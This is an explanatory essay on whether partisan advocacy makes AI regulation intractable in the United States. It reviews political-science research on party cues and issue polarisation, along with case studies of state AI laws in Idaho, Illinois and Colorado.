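# Does polarising advocacy make a new technology impossible to regulate?

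## What does the claim say, and what has to be true for it to hold?

Polarising advocacy is campaigning that ties a cause to one political party or camp, whether or not the campaigners intend it. People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much damage it does. Many of them work in AI safety, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing large-scale harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. A common fear in that field is that campaigning alongside one party will turn the other party against the cause, discredit the experts who raised it and deadlock legislation. Both the worry and the evidence come mostly from the United States, which matters because only two parties can win national power there.

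### The fear of a party split

In its strongest form, the claim is that advocates can bargain with a party that merely dislikes a bill, but not once opposing safety measures has become part of what it means to belong to that party. Since each American party regularly holds either power or enough seats to block legislation, the argument goes, advocates can then achieve little for a long time. One version of the argument was written for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied many AI safety researchers. In the worst case it describes, one party opposes safety measures completely, and there is little long-term hope of averting disasters from AI systems that act on their own or help people with bad intentions.

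*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay for much the same readers, puts the claim more bluntly: "A polarized issue is a stalled issue." It proposes that advocates fight the political battles that AI rules require, such as those over licensing or treaties, but keep quiet in public about housing, immigration and the Middle East, because each unrelated opinion loses them listeners on the other side. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a veteran of campaigns for economic equality and lower emissions, predicts "a lot of trouble" if AI becomes a left–right issue and says this is almost inevitably happening.

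The opposing view is that much major policy has come from one party adopting a cause and pushing it through despite resistance, so a cause that no party adopts may never become policy. One reader of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* similarly argued in reply that safety advocates should have joined the left instead of keeping their distance.

### Closed circles, open contests and the example of guns

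The effective altruists' version borrows its account of how issues change from *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. The book describes two conditions an issue can be in. In a closed policy circle, a few agencies, congressional committees and interest groups handle the issue among themselves, treat it as a technical matter and adjust policy in small steps. In the open political arena, parties fight over the issue, and policy can change suddenly and by a lot. A disaster, a scandal, a social movement or a new moral story in the press can push an issue into the open arena. AI safety began in something like a closed circle. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts that for years researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly discussed the subject among themselves, and insiders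 saw little point in explaining it to anyone else.

Gun control is the cautionary example. Before the 1980s, on this account, American policymakers and experts mostly discussed guns as a question of crime prevention and public safety. At its 1977 convention, the National Rifle Association, the country's main gun owners' organisation, turned from hunting, conservation and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. Guns became a matter of party and identity, and state laws diverged. Some states let people carry guns without a permit, widened the right to use force in self-defence or declared themselves sanctuaries from federal gun law. Others expanded background checks and passed red-flag laws, which let a court take guns from someone it judges dangerous.

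The example is weaker support for the claim than it may seem. Opponents of regulation brought the issue into the open, so the case is not evidence that supporters of regulation cause a party split themselves. The split also led different states to pass more laws, in opposite directions, rather than producing deadlock everywhere. Similarly, in Baumgartner and Jones's framework, policy changes slowly while a closed circle controls it and abruptly once the contest is open. Long paralysis follows only if the two sides are also matched evenly enough to block each other, and disaster without paralysis follows only if the abrupt change goes against safety.

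The argument also includes a concession that a partisan split would not block every measure. Both parties still widely support some gun measures, such as stopping people under domestic violence restraining orders from buying guns, and a party generally hostile to AI safety would almost certainly accept some safety measures too. How bad a split would be therefore depends on how much regulation one thinks AI needs. Someone content with incident reports and a few mandatory tests could accept a split that would look ruinous to someone who thinks human survival depends on worldwide licensing.

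### Salience, politicisation and partisan polarisation

People who warn that AI is becoming "politicised" may be referring to salience, politicisation or partisan polarisation. Salience is how much attention voters and politicians give an issue compared with other issues. Politicisation happens when an issue moves from specialists and committees into open political contest, whether or not the contest follows party lines. Partisan polarisation means that the parties, or their voters, take opposed positions on the issue. The three often occur together, but not always.

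In the days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, terrorism was about as salient as an issue can be, yet Congress authorised military force with only one dissenting vote.

Open disputes that don't split along party lines are also common. In June 2026 the congressional newspaper Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as divided between compromising with Republicans and pursuing sweeping regulation, and a leading House Democrat as undercutting a draft that had sponsors in both parties. AI was already well known by then, so a purer case is Congress's recurring argument over whether to stop changing the clocks twice a year, which sets members of the same party against each other and which few voters rank among the country's problems.

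Parties can also take opposite sides on an issue that almost nobody follows. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, ordered companies with federal contracts to tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, reversed the order in February 1993. George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed the policy again in January 2009. This history comes from *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

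Parties outside the United States also differ over AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches in 33 parliaments, found that these differences had formed even though AI's effect on work took up less than one per cent of all speeches in 2026. Overall, encouraging and investing in AI made up 55.2 per cent of the responses that speakers mentioned, compared with 21.8 per cent for regulation and restriction, but the radical left mentioned regulation and restriction most. Governing parties were also more positive about AI than opposition parties, even after allowing for party family, country and year. A stance that comes with holding office can change at the next election, so it is less fixed than the party identity that American advocates fear.

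This distinction affects what campaigners should do. If only a party split does harm, advocates can seek as much attention as they like, provided they find allies in both parties. Some people in effective altruist circles doubt this is possible. They expect the American parties to divide over any issue that becomes prominent enough, whatever advocates do, so they would rather pass laws before the issue attracts much attention.

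### Four links that can each fail

The claim is a chain of cause and effect with four links:

1. Advocacy ties the issue to one party.
2. The other party's voters and politicians move away from it.
3. The experts who raised the concern lose their standing.
4. Laws fail to pass, come out weak, or fall when power changes hands.

Each can fail on its own. First, an issue may become partisan because of someone other than its advocates. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* blames much of the American split over climate change on industries that spent decades presenting the subject as a left-wing hobby. On AI, the president may have done the same work of dividing the parties. The effective altruists' version assumed that neither major party had a clear stance. By September 2026 President Donald Trump plainly had one, while Democrats agreed that the issue was urgent but not on what to do, according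 to Basu (2026) in *Washington's AI paralysis*, an article for the news site Axios. Basu traced Trump's policy of building faster and regulating less to the first day of his term and to competition with China. Trump's allies in Silicon Valley dismissed safety warnings as a ploy by the dominant AI companies to obtain rules that suit them, which is a complaint about business rather than about the left. If a party takes its position from its president or its donors, more careful campaigning would not have kept its support.

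Even if one party takes up the cause, the other may not abandon it. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a progressive Democrat, want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Basu noted that in the same month the Republican senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk". Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had convinced him that development must slow down. Two Republicans do not represent the whole party, and Rogers was campaigning in a swing state, but Sanders's involvement had not driven every Republican to the other side.

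Experts can stay credible during a party fight if voters judge a finding separately from the politician who repeats it. They can also lose credibility for reasons unrelated to party. For example, listeners may suspect a commercial motive when the people issuing warnings run AI companies. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, has answered these executives by suggesting that they slow themselves down.

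The last step in the claim fails wherever one party has the votes to legislate alone. Bills can also face difficulty without a party split, as the bipartisan House draft did in June when a leading Democrat undercut it.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than any one of its steps. Suppose a reader gives each of three steps a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened: advocates tie the issue to a party, the other party moves away as a result, and its movement blocks or spoils the law. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. This calculation leaves out the standing of experts, because a hostile party can block a bill while respecting the scientists behind it. Discrediting those experts would be a further harm, and it could also cause regulation to fail, since lawmakers who stop believing a warning have less reason to act on it.

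### How the United States makes law

How much a party split matters depends on how many votes a law needs. Democrats and Republicans hold nearly every seat in Congress, so a party short of votes has to get them from the other. A bill must pass both the House of Representatives and the Senate. The president can then veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The Senate also has the filibuster, in which a minority blocks a bill by refusing to end debate. Ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block a bill that the majority supports. Bills on taxes and spending can pass with 51 votes, under strict limits on what they contain. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, according to Franzen (2026) in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. They remain four votes short of 60 in the Senate, and Trump keeps the veto until January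 2029, according to Mesa in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*. Until then, neither party can enact an ordinary AI law by itself.

There are two ways to make policy without going through Congress. A president can issue an executive order, which has the force of law where the Constitution or a statute gives the president authority, but cannot authorise spending beyond what Congress has granted. States can also make their own laws, so a party out of power in Washington can still act at the state level. The federal government can respond with preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December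 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### What counts as tractable

"Impossible to regulate" is too crude when there are this many routes to regulation. An issue is tractable if it is open to regulation, which depends on three separate questions: whether a rule can pass, how strong it is, and how long it lasts.

Stronger rules are often harder to pass. Soft rules require notice, consent or reporting, while hard rules forbid, license or penalise. In September 2026 the Republican Senate leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were pursuing a fairly soft rule, under which companies would have to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Sanders and Casar's ban, which threatens violators with up to 20 years in prison, is near the hard extreme. The House draft from June, sponsored by the Republican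 Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, shows how reaching agreement can mean accepting a weaker rule. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By that group's standard, the draft would have been too weak even if it had passed.

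The filibuster weakens bills even when nobody uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that the prospect of one can persuade a bill's supporters to accept changes they dislike. A party split can therefore weaken a law without defeating it, and a count of bills passed would not show this.

How long a rule lasts depends heavily on what kind of rule it is. The union notices changed with every change of party in the White House between 1993 and 2009 because each president could undo a predecessor's order with a signature. A statute is harder to undo, since repealing it usually takes 60 Senate votes, the same requirement that obstructs new laws. But a hostile president can leave a statute unenforced, and Congress can cut the budget of the agency that applies it.

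## How do voters come to take sides on a technology they know little about?

Few voters know how AI works. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, offered people in the United States, Germany and Italy three descriptions of how chatbots such as ChatGPT operate. Only 24 per cent picked the right one, prediction, which is fewer than would be expected from guessing. Yet 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. On one account, people without technical knowledge take their views on policy from their party; on a rival account, they take them from their own values. The difference matters for the claim that advocates who tie a cause to one party drive the other party's voters away, because voters guided by their own values might leave anyway.

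### How a party cue becomes an opinion

The political scientist John Zaller set out the best-known version of the first account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A voter first has to come across a message and understand it, which people who follow politics do more often. The voter then accepts or resists it. Voters resist messages that clash with their political leanings, but only if they notice the clash. Often the easiest way to notice is to look at who is speaking, which can provide a party cue, a signal of where a party or its leaders stand. A Republican who has no idea whether a ban on superintelligence is workable can still see that Bernie Sanders proposed it. The messages a voter accepts stay in memory as reasons for or against. When a pollster calls, the voter answers from whichever reasons come to mind, so many people have no settled opinion for the poll to measure.

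The model predicts that the best-informed partisans will be the most divided. Suppose Democratic politicians send out ten messages in favour of an AI law and Republican politicians send out ten against it. A Democrat who follows politics closely takes in eight of each. She accepts seven of the Democratic messages but only one of the Republican ones, because she recognises that the others come from the opposing party. A Democrat who pays little attention takes in two of each. He accepts both Democratic messages and one of the Republican ones, because he doesn't recognise its source. If each answers a pollster based on one accepted message chosen at random, she supports the law seven times in eight and he supports it two times in three. The same figures apply in reverse to Republicans, so the gap between the parties is 75 percentage points among attentive voters and 33 points among inattentive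 ones.

If party leaders agree, the same model predicts that attentive voters will too, since these voters hear more of the shared message and have little reason to resist it. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. In 1964, leaders of both parties backed the war, and well-informed liberals and conservatives tended to back it as well. By 1970, prominent liberals had turned against it, and well-informed liberals had followed. Teaching the public more about AI would therefore not prevent a split once leaders disagree, and might widen it.

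### How strong party cues are

Cohen (2003) ran the classic test on American students in *Party Over Policy*. For the first study, he recruited 79 students with strong political leanings and firm views on welfare, and showed them an invented newspaper report about a state welfare scheme. In one version, the scheme paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and was more generous than any real American programme. In the other, it paid $250 and was harsher than any real programme. The report also said that the scheme had the support of 95 per cent of House Democrats and 10 per cent of House Republicans, or the reverse.

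Students rated the scheme from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Liberals gave it 5.46 on average if Democrats backed it and 3.15 if Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.49 if Republicans backed it and 2.69 if Democrats did. Whether the scheme was generous or harsh had no direct effect on either group's ratings.

A second study, of 54 liberal students, added a version with no party information. Students who saw that version rated the generous scheme at 4.75 and the harsh one at 3.31. When party positions were included, students rated a harsh scheme backed by Democrats at 5.00 and a generous one backed by Republicans at 3.20. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party just as much as the others. This is compatible with Zaller's model. In that model, attentive voters split largely because they hear more cues, but Cohen gave the cue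 to everyone in the party conditions.

In a third study, of 31 conservatives, those who saw party positions still reversed their preference, though they remembered about as many details of the schemes as those who did not (9.8 against 10.1), so laziness does not seem to explain the result. A fourth study traced the effect to changes in what students assumed the policy would do and which moral values they thought it served. Students also denied that party had influenced them much. In the first study, they rated its influence at 3.25 out of 7 and that of the policy's details at 5.71.

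Cohen's samples were small, and he chose people likely to care what their party thought. The first study also always paired one party's support with the other's opposition, so it cannot show whether students were following their own side or avoiding the other. A follow-up with 29 liberals gives a partial answer. Average support for the generous scheme was 5.20 among those given no cue and 4.07 among those who read only that Democrats opposed it.

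*Polarizing Cues* (Nicholson, 2012) tested separately whether voters follow their own party's leaders and whether they move away from the other party's. In survey experiments from the 2008 presidential election, an endorsement from John McCain or Barack Obama did not persuade voters in the candidate's own party, but it pushed voters in the other party the opposite way. President George W. Bush's endorsement similarly failed to move Republicans and turned Democrats against a policy. Party names alone did not repel voters in this way. If that holds for AI, a famous politician is a riskier ally for safety advocates than an unnamed group of Democrats. But most bills have sponsors who are less famous than a president or presidential candidate, so the finding may not apply to them.

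Other evidence suggests that support from a politician voters like can sway them more than support from one they dislike. According to Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*, a randomised poll for POLITICO found that the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill Trump endorsed, while Trump's opponents would give up roughly $33 a month in savings to resist him. The dollars were hypothetical, and Trump may have unusual influence over his supporters. In two experiments on an invented trade agreement, Ma and Miles (2025) found that support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. On balance, cues from opponents do repel voters, but whether they repel more than friendly cues attract probably depends on the politician.

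### When arguments stop working

James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus asked in 2013 whether a good argument could overcome a party cue. They gave Americans arguments about offshore oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. People in earlier tests had found some of these arguments strong and others weak. Some participants read that the parties were far apart and internally united, while others read that the parties leaned in different directions but each had members on both sides.

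People moved towards the stronger argument, even against their own party's position, when the parties were not far apart. When the parties were polarised, people followed their own party whichever side had the better argument, and became more confident in the opinion they ended up with. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), which repeats this and similar experiments on AI language models, reports the same pattern in the human participants, who moved towards their party's stance only in the polarised conditions.

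Of these experiments, this one gives the most support to advocates who fear a party split. It suggests that a party can take a position on AI without closing its voters' minds, provided some of its politicians visibly disagree. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, similarly found that partisan reasoning about an energy law depended on whether the law had some supporters in both parties, and on whether the researchers had explicitly asked people to form an accurate opinion. Republicans such as Josh Hawley who warn about AI may therefore matter for more than their votes, because they make it harder to present the issue as one party against the other.

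### Values before parties

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues argue that people can take sides on a technology before any politician tells them to. Their theory, cultural cognition, holds that people judge risks in ways that fit their idea of a good society. It places people on two scales, from hierarchy to equality and from individualism to community. Those who favour hierarchy and individual enterprise tend to play down the dangers of commerce and industry, because accepting those dangers would justify restrictions on activities they value. Those who favour equality and community more readily believe that industry is dangerous.

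Kahan's team tested this in a study published in 2009 on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Most of the more than 1,800 Americans who took part had heard little or nothing about it, and no party had taken a side. Among people who received no further information, about 61 per cent of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians expected the benefits to outweigh the risks. Others read the same two short, balanced paragraphs on possible benefits and risks. Of these readers, 86 per cent of hierarchical individualists expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, compared with 23 per cent of egalitarian communitarians.

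Nanotechnology nevertheless never became a party issue in the United States, so a division that appears in an experiment can go years without appearing in party politics. Kahan's own theory also holds that it matters who makes the argument. In a later study of the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, his team attributed arguments to invented experts. People disagreed more about the vaccine when the experts seemed to hold the values one would expect from their arguments, and less when they did not.

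In 2014 Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay proposed a narrower explanation, solution aversion, in which people deny a problem when they dislike the proposed remedy. In one experiment, Republicans read a scientific statement about rising temperatures and a proposed remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, 22 per cent agreed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55 per cent when it was free-market innovation. Democrats' answers barely depended on the remedy. Liberals also showed solution aversion, playing down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun control. The samples were small, with fewer than 200 people in each experiment, but the idea applies directly to AI because safety advocates usually present its dangers together with proposals to regulate it.

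### Before any party has claimed the technology

The accounts make different predictions for a technology on which no party has a position. If opinions come from party cues, Democrats and Republicans should hold similar views at first, even those who are well informed. They should divide after their leaders do, in whichever direction the leaders choose. Republicans could have become the party of strict AI rules if Trump had favoured such rules from the start. Advocates would then have good reason to worry about which politician adopts their cause first.

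According to cultural cognition theory, voters will start to split as they learn about the technology, even from a neutral source, and the direction is fairly fixed, with egalitarians worrying more and individualists less. Advocates would do little to prevent this by staying away from politicians, although recruiting messengers with unexpected values might help. According to Campbell and Kay, the reaction depends on the proposed remedy, so conservatives would doubt the danger more when they hear about a federal licensing agency than when they hear about a market in safety technology, whoever is speaking.

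AI policy started without party cues, and *How new issues become polarized* attributes its early support among legislators of both parties partly to this. By 2026, views in Congress largely followed party lines, according to NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*.

Surveys that find party differences among voters cannot show whether people follow their party's views or choose a party that already shares theirs. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than others to want AI systems moderated, for example to make them safer or less biased. It suggested that voters were taking signals from their parties, but people who already had these concerns may have chosen those parties. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial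 intelligence*, describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in which beliefs about who will win and lose from AI already matched political preferences. Either explanation could account for that result. Climate change shows how the two explanations can merge over time. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, says it went from a "hard" issue to an "easy" one, meaning that many Americans now react to it by habit and loyalty instead of technical judgement.

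### Experiments on AI itself

The largest recent experiment tested political messages about AI that were not tied to a party. In late 2024 Battiston and colleagues randomly assigned 11,418 participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In each statement, the politician discussed jobs and the economy and promised policies that matched the statement's outlook. The share of participants who wanted politicians to intervene rose by 6.7 percentage points with the pessimistic statement and by 4.0 with the balanced one, and fell by 2.6 with the optimistic one.

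The statements mostly moved people's views closer together. Optimistic statements mainly affected people who started out pessimistic, and pessimistic statements made optimists worry more about job losses. Reactions did not differ significantly by political ideology or between the three countries. This is some evidence against the prediction that information alone will split the public, though ideology is only a rough proxy for Kahan's cultural values and the statements did not cover AI catastrophes.

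Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to mobilise, but they found this effect for only two of their statements. Willingness to sign a petition on AI fell by 3.0 points after the optimistic statement and 3.5 after the balanced one. The pessimistic statement, which is the closest to what advocates of regulation say, increased demand for government action and had no significant effect on willingness to sign.

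In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) linked AI policies to parties in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. They ran it for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that has publicly opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. Each participant considered either a Democratic or a Republican candidate with one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Participants then said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

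Trump voters and those who had backed his Democratic opponent, Kamala Harris, both favoured candidates who supported liability. Republican voters' response to preemption depended on where they lived. In strongly Republican states they turned against Republican candidates who supported it, while in strongly Democratic states they favoured such candidates. Trump had already ordered his administration to draw up a national framework that would limit state laws, so his position had evidently not settled the matter for his own voters. But the experiment measures how a policy affects a candidate's appeal, whereas party-cue theory concerns how a candidate's party affects support for the policy.

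A third experiment shows that party cues can change how people respond to an AI system. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28 per cent less persuasive and led them to argue back more. The warning discredited a source of information, much as a partisan attack might discredit an expert, but the result is weak evidence about support for AI laws.

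None of these experiments is a good test of whether a party's support for AI regulation drives the other party's voters away. A better test would show people the same AI bill with a Democratic sponsor, a Republican sponsor or none, and measure their support for it. It would also vary whether the sponsor was a famous politician, since Nicholson's results suggest this matters.

### How far the results carry

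Participants in these experiments usually read a message once and answer questions minutes later. Outside a survey, many would never have seen the message, and others would have heard the opposing side the same day. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. The effect of a single cue may fade just as quickly. A party that repeats its position for years could have a much larger effect, which experiments with a single exposure cannot measure.

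Studies that use invented policies probably exaggerate the power of cues, because nobody has an earlier opinion to defend. Cohen expected party influence to be weaker on issues such as abortion, whose moral meaning people have already settled. But voters can also follow their party on real laws. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa used two welfare reforms in Finland as a natural experiment and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to reforms their own party had initiated. Finland has many parties, so this effect is not limited to the American system. The influence of an opposing party may be harder to reproduce there, since a voter's party has several opponents and some of them may be its coalition partners.

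The party cues in these studies also come from parties and politicians, whereas people in AI safety worry about the effect of campaigners. A campaign group that endorses no one can still become associated with a party if a well-known politician takes up its proposal. A group can also work closely with one party without most voters knowing.

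## What divides lawmakers over a new technology?

Voters often don't know which campaigners are behind a bill, but lawmakers usually do. They see who sponsors it, who testifies for it and which committee it goes to. They also vote on exact wording, so a legislator who wants AI regulated can still reject a particular licence or reporting duty. *How new issues become polarized*, by the political scientists Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, studies this stage of lawmaking through a survey of American state legislators and the debates over five AI bills that became law between 2019 and 2022.

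### Four possible triggers

Jacobson and colleagues look at four features of a bill, or of the debate around it, that can turn a new subject into a party dispute.

Two things that can divide lawmakers are how a law's supporters define the problem and what the law would make people do. Supporters can object to hiring software because applicants don't know that a program is judging them, or because the program may discriminate by race. American parties have fought over racial discrimination for decades, but they have no long-held positions on software that nobody can inspect. Republicans are also more likely to object to a law that enlarges the government or burdens businesses.

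Who takes part also matters. Legislators often know which party an insurance association or a civil rights group usually sides with, whereas a computer science professor may seem neutral. The remaining trigger is the policy area where the bill ends up. Political scientists call such an area a policy subsystem, which consists of the people who regularly deal with a subject, such as criminal justice or insurance, along with their alliances and usual arguments. A bill that enters a subsystem tends to pick up its existing disputes.

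AI had no subsystem of its own in 2019, so supporters of a bill could present facial recognition as a matter of policing, schools or privacy. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping, which means looking for the policy area where a proposal will meet the least resistance. It resembles venue shopping, in which campaigners choose between institutions, for example by going to court after losing in a legislature, but a subsystem shopper can stay in the same legislature and change what the bill appears to be about.

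### Agreement on the problem, division over the remedy

In December 2021 the researchers emailed all 7,355 state legislators. 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2 per cent. Nobody replied from California or Texas. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators. The people who answered were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

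Legislators from both parties wanted government to act. Overall, 65 per cent said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 96 per cent wanted AI carefully managed. 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans chose to describe AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern rather than a problem that would be fairly easy to address. Forty-five per cent supported a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, with no significant difference between the parties.

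The lawmakers disagreed much more about how far government should go. Among Democrats, 67 per cent chose formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Another 53 per cent of Republicans wanted government to monitor companies and offer incentives without formal regulation, and 8 per cent preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support giving government more AI staff and expertise.

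The gap between the parties also depended on how the technology was used. Among Democrats, 51 per cent thought the risks of AI in policing outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65 and 29 per cent. The parties nearly agreed about self-driving cars, which worried 28 per cent of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans, and about the systems that recommend products and posts online, which worried 53 and 48 per cent.

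The survey included just over 40 Democrats, so it could easily have missed a real ten-point gap between the parties. This makes its findings of agreement less reliable than its findings of large differences. The difference over formal regulation is too large to dismiss because of the small sample. It also predates ChatGPT's release and widespread campaigning by AI safety groups for public support, so those later campaigns cannot have created it.

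It also did not rule out formal regulation. If these shares applied to a chamber of 100 members, half from each party, about 53 would favour formal regulation, enough for a simple majority but not to overcome a filibuster in the US Senate. Legislators who favour regulation in principle may still vote against a particular bill.

### Idaho drops bias and keeps transparency

Jacobson and colleagues studied how legislators behaved when considering real bills by reading the committee and floor debates, examining the votes and researching the main participants. They found 19 AI laws that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Most set up study groups, encouraged innovation or increased government's capacity to deal with AI. Six regulated AI directly, and the researchers studied five of these. They excluded an Alabama law on facial recognition because they could not get enough legislative records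 and already had a similar case from Colorado.

The 2019 Idaho bill dealt with pretrial risk assessment software, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges can use the estimate to decide whom to release before trial. The original bill required evidence that the software was free of bias, and supporters told a House committee that such software could introduce racial bias into the courts.

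This argument was poorly received. One representative denied that the systems were biased in this way. A lawyer speaking for the state's criminal defence attorneys said the existing bail system's discrimination against people without money was a real injustice, while bias in algorithms was only a theoretical one. It was also unclear how anyone would prove that a system had no bias.

The bill's Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then focused more on a different complaint, that nobody could tell how heavily the software weighted each fact about a defendant. The bill narrowly passed the committee, and Chaney agreed to amend it. The final version dropped the bias requirement but opened all documents about the software to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

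Chaney and his allies also moved the debate away from criminal justice. Chaney held up a mobile phone and asked what people would come to accept just because it arrived as technology. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which many conservatives regard as left-wing, described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The lawsuit interested some legislators who had opposed the bill, because it suggested that such software could get the state into trouble in any of its services. In this case, the ACLU helped to win over sceptics in a Republican legislature, which people who worry about polarising advocacy would not expect.

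Idaho's bail companies also had a strong interest in the result, because they make money when defendants have to pay for bail and the software helps judges release people without it. The head of their trade association, the American Bail Coalition, helped draft and amend the bill and testified for it. Republicans may have supported the bill partly because an established industry wanted it. A change of argument can therefore accompany a unanimous vote, but this case doesn't show how many votes the new argument won.

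### Illinois moves from notice to reporting

In 2019, Illinois passed a law requiring employers to tell job applicants about any AI used to analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. Supporters described this as an ordinary courtesy that should apply to many technologies, and a Republican representative called it a good "personal protection bill". The bill met no serious opposition. At one House hearing, two of the three people registered in support represented the Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation.

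In 2021 legislators amended the law to cover employers who relied only on AI to decide which applicants got an in-person interview. The amendment required these employers to report the race and ethnicity of those who applied, those who got interviews and those who were hired. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended the change as "dipping our toe in the water" and pointed out that it involved no fee, application or certification. It also had no enforcement provisions. A small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it, and some legislators said it would burden small businesses.

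The amendment required more of employers than the original law and shifted the purpose from privacy to racial bias. Meanwhile, the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 and the protests that followed had made racial justice a much more prominent dispute between the parties. This case is not enough to tell how much each change contributed to the lost votes. It does show that even a reporting duty with no penalty can lose votes, although most of the bipartisan support survived.

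### Colorado splits over the softer rule

Colorado passed two AI laws a year apart. The 2021 law addressed discrimination by insurers' data and algorithms and required companies to test their own systems and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for drastic changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote, with Republicans against it.

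The 2022 law was stricter. It temporarily barred police and public schools from acquiring new facial recognition systems, set interim rules and created a working group to develop permanent ones. Yet some Republicans voted for it, including some who had spoken strongly against the insurance bill.

Six academics gave evidence about facial recognition's effectiveness and bias, and all supported restrictions. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, one from the Security Industry Association and the other from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company founded in 2017 that had little lobbying experience. Potential users were divided. The association of police chiefs supported a pause until there were clear rules, while the director of a police information-sharing group said that facial recognition could improve public safety if the law properly controlled its use.

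Racial discrimination came up in both debates, but in 2022 it was one of several concerns. The facial recognition bill also combined policing with education. Jacobson and colleagues treat this combination as successful subsystem shopping, since a bill only about the police might have restarted the parties' usual argument about crime.

Republicans opposed the insurance bill more strongly than the facial recognition bill, even though the facial recognition bill had harder rules. This was probably because the insurance bill imposed duties on a large private industry that was united against it, while the facial recognition bill restricted government bodies. In the survey, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as a source of advice on AI. The insurers' opposition therefore likely did at least as much to produce the party-line vote as the civil rights groups' support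 did. Campaigners with a more neutral image might have met the same resistance.

The survey gives some reason to think the academics may have helped. Legislators in both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups, on average, when asked whom policymakers should listen to on the ethical and social effects of AI. But so many other things differed between the two Colorado bills that nobody can say how much the academics mattered.

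### Agreement that may not last

The bills with the broadest support mostly required companies or officials to disclose something. Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on soft rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which the parties vote for the same bill but want different things from it.

A Democrat might support a duty to notify applicants as the most that could pass at the time and a first step towards tougher rules, while a Republican might support it as an easy way to avoid those rules and a sign that the state accepts the use of AI in hiring. Mary Flowers, a Democratic representative in Illinois, warned that notice alone might do nothing about racial discrimination while giving employers a justification for using the software. If legislators have such different aims, their agreement ends when somebody proposes tougher rules.

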